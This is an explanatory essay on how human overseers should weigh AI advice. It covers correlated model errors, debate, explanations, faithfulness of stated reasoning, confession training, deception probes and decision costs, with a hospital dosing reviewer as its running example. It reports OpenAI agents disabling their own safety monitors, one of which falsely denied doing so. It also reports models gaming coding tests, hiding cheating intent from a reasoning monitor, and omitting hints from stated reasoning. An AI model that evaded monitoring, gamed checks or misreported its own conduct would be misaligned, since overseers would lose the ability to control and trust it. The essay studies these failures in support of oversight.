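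People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. With the human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%. Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", which may partly explain why it was more persuasive. In a follow-up study with another model, DeepSeek v3, misleading arguments lowered accuracy from 75% to 58%.

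The share of participants who followed Claude when it argued for a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. Participants also followed it less after a question on which it had argued for the wrong answer and they had stayed confident of the right one. But Claude was misleading them on about half of the questions, so they had plenty of chances to notice. A source that followed Sobel's logic would have been honest on the first nine questions and lied only on the tenth.

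The experiment shows ability but doesn't settle motive, because the models were following instructions. Developers' reports about their own systems bear more directly on motive. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its AI agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. One agent, which had been told not to send messages on a workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. The other removed its monitor and then told the programmer that it had not, a denial also reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

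For someone deciding whether to believe an AI, the denial matters more than the removal. The programmer was overseeing the system and asked about its conduct, and it gave a false answer when the truth would have counted against it. The disclosure doesn't show how often this happens, since it describes incidents without counting the jobs that went normally, but it does show that the probability isn't zero.

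### Intent or trained habit

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the two agents' behavior. It had not determined whether they were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

The harmless explanation is fairly convincing for the agent that switched off the alerts, because an agent that takes "don't send messages" literally might count an alert as a message. The false denial is harder to explain this way, though not impossible. A language model produces a report of its own actions the way it produces any other text, and it may write the report that usually follows a successful job without consulting a record of what it did. On this view, a false denial is a habit, much like inventing a citation. Wen and colleagues' small models learned to argue for false conclusions because training had rewarded winning approval, although nobody had told them to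 deceive.

One reason to suspect something closer to intent is that the error was convenient for the system. A system that was merely careless should sometimes report misconduct it didn't commit. If its false reports nearly always leave out real misconduct and hardly ever add any, carelessness is a poor explanation. One incident can't reveal such a pattern, but comparing many reports with activity logs could. Even a one-sided pattern could come from habit rather than intent, since training that penalized admitting failures would produce false denials and few false confessions.

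Philosophers who doubt that AI systems have beliefs, as Magnus does about chatbots, will say that the agent could not have intended to mislead. If they are right, and lying requires believing the opposite of what one says, then the agent didn't lie. That leaves open whether the programmer should have believed it. *Lying and deception in games* defines deception by the beliefs a message produces, so its definition applies whether or not the agent has beliefs.

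Whether a reviewer needs to know if the advisor meant to mislead depends on what she is trying to do. If she has caught a false report, she can stop relying on it without knowing why the advisor gave it. To predict the next one, she needs to know what triggers false reports. If the advisor gives them whenever a task has gone badly, she can set up tasks that go badly and measure how often it happens. If it gives them only when nobody is likely to find out, her measurements will be too low. Asking whether the advisor meant to mislead is an imperfect substitute for asking what triggers the false reports, because a rigid habit could depend on the chance of discovery and a real intention might not.

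Intent would matter more in untested situations. A habit tends to appear in conditions like those that produced it, while a system pursuing a goal could find new ways to reach it after its developer had blocked the old ones. The remedy also differs, because clearer instructions might fix an agent that is too literal but would do little about one that tends to avoid being watched.

### When suspicion is justified

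Any AI advisor might deceive people on any question, so that possibility can't justify distrusting this advisor on this question in particular. The reviewer needs evidence that distinguishes this case from the others.

Whether to suspect a motive depends partly on who would gain from bad advice. A false answer about converting milligrams to micrograms benefits nobody, so the user can treat an error there as incompetence. A recommendation to buy the vendor's own monitoring module benefits the vendor, so there is a possible motive to mislead, as there was with the health insurer's risk scores for its customers. A motive is weak evidence, because honest advisors also recommend their makers' products when the products are good. It is stronger evidence if the user is unlikely ever to discover that the advice was bad.

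The hospital can get stronger evidence by changing who gains, or who is watching, while keeping the facts the same. It could ask the advisor to assess one module twice, once under the vendor's name and once under a competitor's. It could also present 100 past changes it knows to be unsafe, each once as an obvious test and once as an ordinary request. Suppose the advisor calls 30 of them safe in the tests and 55 safe in the ordinary requests. The changes are identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. The ordinary requests may be messier and harder to read, but the hospital can check whether that explains the gap by making the tests equally messy. If the gap remains, the reviewer is justified in distrusting the advisor when it calls a change safe in ordinary use, whatever causes the gap.

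Incidents elsewhere are weaker evidence about the dosing advisor, because it only answers questions, while OpenAI's agents could change software and switch off monitors. The reviewer should raise her 5% somewhat if her advisor runs on the same model as those agents, and more if it has also given false accounts of its own work. Researchers are also trying to detect deception from a model's internal workings, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the advisor says.

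Suspicion becomes unfalsifiable when every possible result supports it. Someone may take an advisor's mistakes as sabotage and its perfect record as cunning, but probability theory rules out this combination. Before she checks anything, her probability that the advisor is strategic must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the three-hypothesis example, there is a 31% chance of 100 clean checks, which would raise her suspicion to 16%, and a 69% chance of at least one error, which would lower it to zero:

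0.31 × 16% + 0.69 × 0% ≈ 5%

A clean record can raise her suspicion only if an error would have lowered it. If she would also explain away an error as a deliberate disguise, she has switched to a different hypothesis, that the advisor imitates a good one perfectly whenever anyone checks. Such an advisor would produce the same record as a good one, so no record can count for or against this hypothesis. She may still give it some probability, but she has to base that probability on other evidence, such as how comparable systems have behaved, and she shouldn't raise it with each correct answer.

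Distrust that no evidence could reduce also fails Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted distrust. Between people, such distrust can sustain itself, because a source whose answers are always ignored has no reason to make them informative. Cheap-talk models always include this outcome. But an AI advisor whose training is finished won't change its answers just because one reviewer ignores them.

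## Second opinions, explanations and stated reasoning

A reviewer who doubts an advisor's answer can ask a second advisor. She then has to decide which to believe if the two disagree, or how much more confident to be if they agree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another while remaining a novice. His novice has no opinion on the subject that she trusts enough to settle the dispute, so she has to judge the experts themselves.

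### Choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have. An overseer can obtain most of them for AI advisors, at least in part:

| Kind of evidence | What an overseer of AI can obtain |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against their rivals' | Plenty, at almost no cost, but language models can also argue well for false answers |
| Agreement from other experts | Easy to get from other AI systems, which may share the first one's errors |
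| Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including credentials | Benchmark scores and certificates, if they cover the same product and kind of case |
| The experts' interests and biases | The vendor's fees, but usually not what training rewarded |
| The experts' past records | Good evidence wherever the right answers later become known |

Goldman thinks an advisor's past record may be the novice's best evidence. To use it, she has to know which past answers were right, and he argues that she may be able to find out later, because a question that is too hard for novices at one time can be easy at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, the dosing reviewer can check the AI's record once her hospital has established which past changes were safe.

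Experts' arguments are harder for a novice to use, because she usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, and warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is. Polish is an even weaker sign of expertise in a language model. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether a novice faced with conflicting experts can reliably get from doubt to a better-justified judgment.

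### What agreement is worth

It seems natural to side with the larger number of experts, but Goldman shows that numbers may add nothing. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement is no extra evidence, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. The value of a second opinion depends on how the second source behaves once the first has given its answer:

likelihood ratio of agreement = P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

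A second source that blindly follows the first always agrees with it, whether the first is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two agreement rates is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a source that agrees only 40% of the time, if it agrees equally often in both cases.

Take two invented advisors, each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Over 1,000 questions, their answers might overlap in either of these ways:

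| | Independent errors | Second repeats 60% of the first's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| They disagree | 320 | 160 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 86% |

When two advisors' errors are independent, their agreement raises the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 16:1, a likelihood ratio of 4. When their errors overlap, the ratio is only 1.5, but they agree more often, on 840 questions instead of 680. A reviewer reassured by frequent agreement would therefore prefer the pair whose agreement is weaker evidence.

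Disagreement also becomes less useful when the advisors' errors overlap. When the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right, because they are equally accurate, but she at least knows which answers to check. The second advisor disagrees with 160 of the first one's 200 wrong answers when their errors are independent, but with only 80 when they overlap.

In the dosing example, suppose the reviewer asks a second advisor with the same error rates as the first. If their errors are independent, the risk that the change is unsafe falls from 3.3% after one answer of "safe" to about 1% after two. If the second advisor instead passes 80% of the unsafe changes that the first has passed, and still passes 98% of the safe ones, the risk falls only to 2.7%.

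Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first. The second expert can reach the answer by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can examine the first expert's reasons and look for objections the first missed. Goldman normally expects some independence among scientists, but he also points out that people in one field are often influenced by the same third party. AI advisors that learned from much of the same text are likely to have this problem too.

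People value independent second opinions but may not give them more weight than dependent ones. *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch) describes an experiment in which participants investigated an imaginary warehouse fire. One expert had already reported arson. Most participants preferred to hear next from an expert who had not seen that report, but their beliefs changed about as much after a report from an expert who had. Every participant read both of these later reports and had to imagine having seen only one of them, which may have hidden a difference. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) found that people did rate agreeing experts as less reliable after learning that the experts had all studied at the same school.

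### How often AI systems share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models and also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

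The 60% in Kim and colleagues' study measures something different from the 60% in the invented example, because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Its models judged which of two responses was better, so two models that were both wrong had to give the same answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent models would. So when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time.

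If the three models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93% of the time, barely better than one model alone. On a second set of questions, the vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent models a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

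Here *n* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two sets of instructions each, was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4. Adding smaller models to a group of leading ones brought in more independent evidence, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three, so a second advisor has to be accurate as well as different.

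*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case of models making the same mistakes. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

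Two models' errors don't always overlap much. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers departed from what 62 tasks required. The correlation between Claude's departures and Gemini's was only 0.12, while the correlations among several other models averaged 0.90. A hospital therefore has reason to measure the overlap between its own two advisors, which it could do by giving the second the unsafe changes that the first approved in testing. If the first approved 30 such changes and the second approves 24 of them, the second repeats about 80% of the first's dangerous errors, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 60% to 90%.

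Asking one model repeatedly is cheaper, but it may repeat its errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed an experiment in which GPT-4.1 (from 2025) and two smaller versions answered each hard science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Kalai and colleagues had better results with a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, when it withheld answers that changed on a second try. Consistency is usually some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on the model and the questions.

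AI reviewers also tend to favor work that resembles their own. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to theirs, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. They also cite earlier research in which AI judges favored their own output. An AI system is therefore a poor choice to review a change it wrote to the dosing software.

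### Debate between advisors

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges which is right. They hoped that a judge who could not find the flaw in a false argument alone would recognize it when the opposing system pointed it out. Because the sides are assigned, one system argues against an answer even when both would have given it. But if the systems share a blind spot, the one defending the correct answer may lack the fact that would win the argument.

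Akbir Khan and colleagues produced the best-known early success with debate in 2024. Their debaters argued over questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. However, the debaters knew much more than the judges because they had the story and could quote from it. In experiments that gave debaters no such advantage, debate has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly.

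Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. People chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In a comparison group, a single AI consultant argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

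Debate looks only slightly better than one-sided advice in these figures. The people who read debates began below the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy would have risen somewhat even if the debate had only made them drop their first answers and guess. Groups of human judges did better when the researchers took a weighted vote, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment, found a similar advantage when people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had strong opinions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while one-sided advice left it at about 60%. One-sided advice did the most harm to people who began with mainstream scientific views, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56%.

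Debate has been less dependable with AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. They also had groups of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. When the judges were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. They also cite work from 2026 in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses.

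Even after a debate, people misjudged 30% of the COVID-19 claims and 42% of the scientific ones. Those error rates are far too high to approve drug doses on a judge's verdict. A debate may still give the dosing reviewer useful objections. If the opposing advisor says a change removes the dose limit for kidney patients, she can check the code for the limit, whichever advisor argued better.

### When explanations help

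An explanation from a single advisor has the weakness of one-sided advice, because nobody points out what it omits. In 2025, Valdemar Danry and colleagues had people judge true and false news headlines with help from an AI. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict with no explanation did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. People found explanations less credible when the reasoning was logically invalid. This gives them some protection, but an advisor can also reason validly from a false premise.

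Honest explanations can mislead too. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Like a general increase in trust, this reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations had a similar effect on readers.

Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having people solve mazes with an AI that suggested the way out. In hard mazes, tracing a route unaided took a lot of effort, and people often accepted wrong suggestions. They did so less when an explanation made the suggested route easy to check. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could check the answer themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of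 checking against its benefits. If so, some over-reliance occurs because checking takes effort, and a better explanation can reduce that effort.

For the dosing reviewer, "this change is safe because it preserves the adjustment for kidney function" is a poor explanation, since checking it takes almost as long as reviewing the change. A better explanation would show each step in calculating the old and new doses for a particular patient, which she could check with a calculator in a minute or two. She should choose the patient herself, because the advisor could pick one for whom a faulty change happens to work.

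### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A reviewer who reads "I checked the newborn limit and it is unchanged" learns something about the advisor's work only if the advisor made that check and it affected the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning was faithful by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note marking one option as correct. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change. In those cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The rest of the time, it gave other grounds for the answer.

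Stated reasoning that doesn't mention an improper influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, its reasoning left the hint out 75% of the time. At that rate, even if a model's reasoning never mentioned unused hints, an omission would be only 1.3 times as likely when the hint had no influence as when it decided the answer. An admission is much stronger evidence that the hint had an influence, since a model's reasoning is unlikely to cite an ignored hint as the basis for the answer.

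Stated reasoning can reveal more on long tasks, where a model may need to write down intermediate steps to do the work at all. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one AI model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. The monitor caught 95% of certain cheats when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

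The researchers then penalized the model during training whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer wrote about it. The reasoning had lost much of its value as evidence, just as a confident tone does when training rewards it. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the developer has trained the advisor to produce reasoning that looks good. The 95% applies to one model and a few kinds of cheating, so she cannot expect the same detection rate from her own advisor.

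### Asking the advisor to confess

Developers can also train models to report their own misconduct. In late 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a "confession", a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated to get a better score was not penalized for admitting it.

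In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. To decide how far to trust a report of no misbehavior, an overseer needs a different figure, the share of misbehavior that the model failed to confess. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have concealed or overlooked more than a fifth of its misbehavior.

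A model can also confess only to failings it recognizes. If an advisor mistakes an unsafe change for a safe one, it will not know there is anything to report. An overseer also cannot assume that a system without such training will answer honestly about its own conduct, as the false denial by one of OpenAI's agents showed.

### Detectors that read internal activity

Other methods examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, rather than its statements. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell honest from deceptive responses using the activity inside Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

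Even at those rates, most alarms could be false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an advisor deceives its user in one answer out of 1,000. Over 100,000 answers, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. An alarm would still be strong evidence, because it would raise the chance of deception from 0.1% to about 9%. That would justify a closer look at the answer, but not the conclusion that the advisor had lied.

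The calculation assumes the 95% figure, which is the hardest number to establish. To measure how many lies a detector misses, researchers need a collection of statements they know to be lies. For each statement, they need evidence that the model had the correct answer and gave a different one to mislead, because a false statement may also be a mistake.

Researchers usually get examples of lying by telling a model to lie, giving it a role that calls for lying or training it to deceive. A detector that does well on such examples may have learned to recognize the instruction or the role, and could miss a model that misleads people without either. In 2025 Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued that researchers still lacked the examples needed to evaluate these detectors properly. Liars' Bench, also from 2025, collected several kinds of lies from four models and found that existing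 detectors systematically missed some kinds.

This is the reference-class problem again, made harder because perhaps nobody knows whether the class contains the right kind of case. A hospital can build its own set of unsafe changes, but it can't easily build a set of lies its advisor has told for the advisor's own reasons. If a vendor offers a lie detector, the hospital should ask how the vendor obtained the lies used to test it, and whether any came from situations like the reviewer's. Even a perfect lie detector would miss honest mistakes, which are the most ordinary danger, and all 30 of the unsafe changes that the dosing advisor passes in every 1,000 could be honest mistakes.

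## Accept, check, suspend judgment or reject

Evidence about an advisor leaves an overseer with a probability that its answer is wrong. What she should do about that depends on what each mistake would cost. In the dosing example, suppose that approving an unsafe change costs 100, on a scale that combines harm to patients with money and time. Rejecting a safe change costs 5 and a full check costs 2. Assume for now that a full check always reveals whether a change is safe, and that rejecting an unsafe one costs nothing. All these figures are invented. If *p* is the chance that the change is unsafe, the expected costs are:

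- accept: 100p
- check: 2
- reject: 5(1 − p)

After an ordinary "safe" the risk is 3.3%, so accepting costs 3.3 on average, rejecting 4.8 and checking 2. The reviewer should check, even though the change is very probably safe. Accepting becomes the cheapest choice when the risk is below 2%, and rejecting when it is above 60%. The same formulas apply to the other situations she has met:

| What she knows | Risk | Accept | Check | Reject | Cheapest |
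|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", high confidence | 1% | 1 | 2 | 5.0 | Accept |
| "Safe", no confidence mark | 3.3% | 3.3 | 2 | 4.8 | Check |
| "Safe", but the advisor read the wrong file | 10% | 10 | 2 | 4.5 | Check |
| "Safe", but a trial run gave an odd dose | 67% | 67 | 2 | 1.6 | Reject |
| "Unsafe" | 80% | 80 | 2 | 1.0 | Reject |

With these costs, the original advisor saves the reviewer only 86. Without it, she would check all 1,000 changes at a total cost of 2,000. With it, she still checks the 912 it marks "safe" and rejects the other 88, 18 of which are safe, for a total of 1,914. Advice saves money only when it changes what she does, and she would have checked those 912 changes anyway. If the advisor also marks its confidence, she can accept 700 changes, check 212 and reject 88, which lowers the total to 1,214.

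She doesn't always need a precise estimate of the risk. Testing the advisor on 100 unsafe changes put the likelihood ratio of "safe" between 2.5 and 4.5, which means a risk between 2.4% and 4.3%, and she should check at either end of that range. But if a mistake could kill someone and she sets the loss at 10,000, accepting has the lowest expected loss only when the risk is below 0.02%, and a hospital's own records can't establish that an advisor is that reliable.

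### When the check can fail

Real checks miss things. If a check catches a share *d* of the unsafe changes and never rejects a safe one, its expected cost is:

2 + 100p(1 − d)

At a risk of 3.3%, using a check that catches 80% of unsafe changes has an expected loss of about 2.7, which is still better than accepting the change unchecked. With this check, she should accept without checking only if the risk is below 2.5%, up from 2%. If the check catches less than about 61% of unsafe changes, accepting unchecked is better at the 3.3% risk.

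A check's value depends on the share of unsafe changes it catches among those the advisor has already passed. A reviewer who catches 80% of unsafe changes in general might catch only half of the ones that fooled the advisor, if the same features fool her. Her check would then cost 3.6, more than accepting. Checks can also reject good work. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, participants turned down about 34% of the bad recommendations and 15% of the good ones. A dosing check with those rates would cost 4.9, slightly more than rejecting every change unchecked. The hospital would do better to use a different kind of check, such as a trial run, than to ask the reviewer to look harder.

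### What a defeater allows her to do

An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that the advisor read the wrong file, returns the reviewer's estimate of the risk to its starting value of 10%. A 10% risk justifies checking the change but not rejecting it, whatever the advisor answered. If the advisor had called the change unsafe, her estimate drops from 80% to 10%, and she should check the change she was about to reject.

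Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* explains why more of the same evidence doesn't help once there is reason to distrust its source. Fred sees widgets that look red, and then a colleague tells him that red light is shining on them. His impressions no longer count as evidence of the widgets' color, no matter how vivid the red is or how often he looks again. Likewise, if the reviewer asks the advisor again about the same wrong file, a more emphatic "safe" adds no evidence. A log showing that the advisor received the right file after all would make its original answer count as evidence again, because the log doesn't depend on the advisor's judgment.

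Undercutting can also be partial. If she thinks there is an even chance that the advisor read the wrong file, the risk is about 6.6%, halfway between 3.3% and 10%.

The right response to a rebutting defeater depends on its strength. The odd dose in the trial run is enough to justify rejection. A warning sign only three times as common in unsafe changes as in safe ones would raise the risk from 3.3% to about 9%, so she should check.

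### Suspending judgment

An overseer who suspends judgment neither believes nor disbelieves that the change is safe. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who can consult an AI rarely do this. The overseer must also still decide what to do, because the wards will keep using one version of the software or the other while she makes up her mind. In practice she holds the change back, which has its own drawbacks.

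Suspending judgment makes sense when better evidence is on its way. Suppose a trial run will finish soon and that, as before, odd doses turn up for 60% of unsafe changes and 1% of safe ones. If she waits for the result, then rejects the change if an odd dose appears and accepts it otherwise, her expected loss is about 1.4 plus whatever the delay adds. Waiting is better than an immediate full check as long as the delay adds less than about 0.6. If no evidence is coming, suspending judgment is in effect rejecting the change without telling anyone.

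Philosophers often recommend suspending judgment when equals disagree. The reasoning, as Lackey (2018) sets it out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, is that if two experts think each other equally likely to be wrong, neither has a good reason to prefer their own belief. But disagreement between equals can still change what an onlooker should believe. Suppose two advisors have the dosing advisor's error rates and make independent mistakes. If one answers "safe" and the other "unsafe", the risk rises from 10% to about 54%, because "unsafe" is much stronger evidence than "safe". The onlooker should therefore check the change, though she has little idea whether it is safe.

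### Deferring to a better judge

In all these calculations the reviewer combines the advisor's answer with whatever else she knows. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when the advisor is the better judge. On their view, called preemptionism, an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons on the question. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. A driver in a hurry still has a reason to keep going but doesn't weigh it against the law.

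The main argument for preemptionism concerns track records. Suppose an advisor is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a reviewer is right on 80%, with independent errors. Over 1,000 questions they disagree on 230, and the advisor is right on 190 of those. If the reviewer always follows the advisor, she will be right 950 times. If she sides with herself in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only 900 times. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashed 75% of the time and a red light flashed the rest. Rats always bet on green and were right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, a strategy that is right only 62.5% of the time.

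Lackey has two good replies. First, the reviewer would also be right 950 times if she treated the advisor's verdict as a reason that always outweighed her own, so the argument doesn't show that she should discard her own reasons. Second, she can be right more than 950 times by following the advisor except when she is certain that it is wrong. If she is certain in 20 of the disagreements and right in 15 of those, she will be right 960 times in total.

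Zagzebski and Lackey both discuss a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski says the patient may then stop treating the doctor as an authority. But the patient can recognize the advice as absurd only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, which, as Lackey points out, is weighing evidence. Lackey adds that someone who has set aside all other evidence has very little to rely on if she later has to abandon the authority. A hospital that withdrew a faulty AI advisor would have this problem if its reviewers had stopped forming their own views.

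Grundmann defends preemption differently, arguing that an expert has usually already considered the layperson's evidence and weighed it better. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict will count it twice or weigh it badly. In the dosing case, suppose the reviewer sees a passing test report that is three times as common with safe changes as with unsafe ones. If she combines this with the advisor's "safe", her estimate of the risk falls from 3.3% to 1.1% and she accepts the change. But if the advisor's answer already took the report into account, the risk is still 3.3% and she should have checked.

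According to Grundmann, the argument fails if the layperson has relevant evidence that the expert lacks, if the expert is speaking outside the field, or if the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. Even when it succeeds, it excludes only reasons that belong to the expert's field. A patient told to take 4,000 pills an hour can still reason that she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them.

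It is unclear how often an expert has considered everything. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed without knowing whether the instructor had thought about his reasons at all. Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that if a person has a good independent reason for a belief and an authority shares that belief, the reason and the authority's verdict together support it better than the verdict alone.

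Benjamin Lange applies the dispute to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, and argues that the objections to preemption become stronger there. An AI system's good record can lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know, and it shows no hesitation when it hasn't. If it gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who discards her own reasoning has nothing to put in its place. Lange therefore treats an AI's output as one reason among others. In his account, users should withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

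- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise they should defer. In practice this is close to Grundmann's position, since he also lets people use unshared evidence and the disagreement of other experts. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's own reason should count only as far as it adds information to the advisor's answer. Preemption is correct if the advisor made full use of the reason, because its remaining likelihood ratio is then 1, but it throws away evidence if the advisor never had the reason. Lange suggests giving the system the reason and asking for a new assessment. That is sensible, but the reviewer should present the reason neutrally, because a sycophantic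 advisor may change its answer only to agree with her.

A reviewer who is usually the worse judge should therefore rarely overrule the advisor on a feeling. She needs a specific reason, and she should record how often her overrulings are right, because they improve her accuracy only if more than half are. A check needs much less justification: at the invented costs, a suspicion that proves correct one time in 30 is enough. She can reasonably check a change even if she accepts that the advisor is the better judge and believes the change is probably safe.

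### How people and AI perform together

Experiments can partly test whether people overrule AI in the right places. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

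The result depended on who was the better judge. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
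| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. People who could barely recognize a fake review had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. Lackey's policy of following an authority except when one is certain is weak here because a poor judge's certainty may be unreliable.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss has reappeared in newer research. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. It found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments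 that also tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital.

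People can trust AI advice too much or too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. It also cites evidence that people discount AI advice when it is right.

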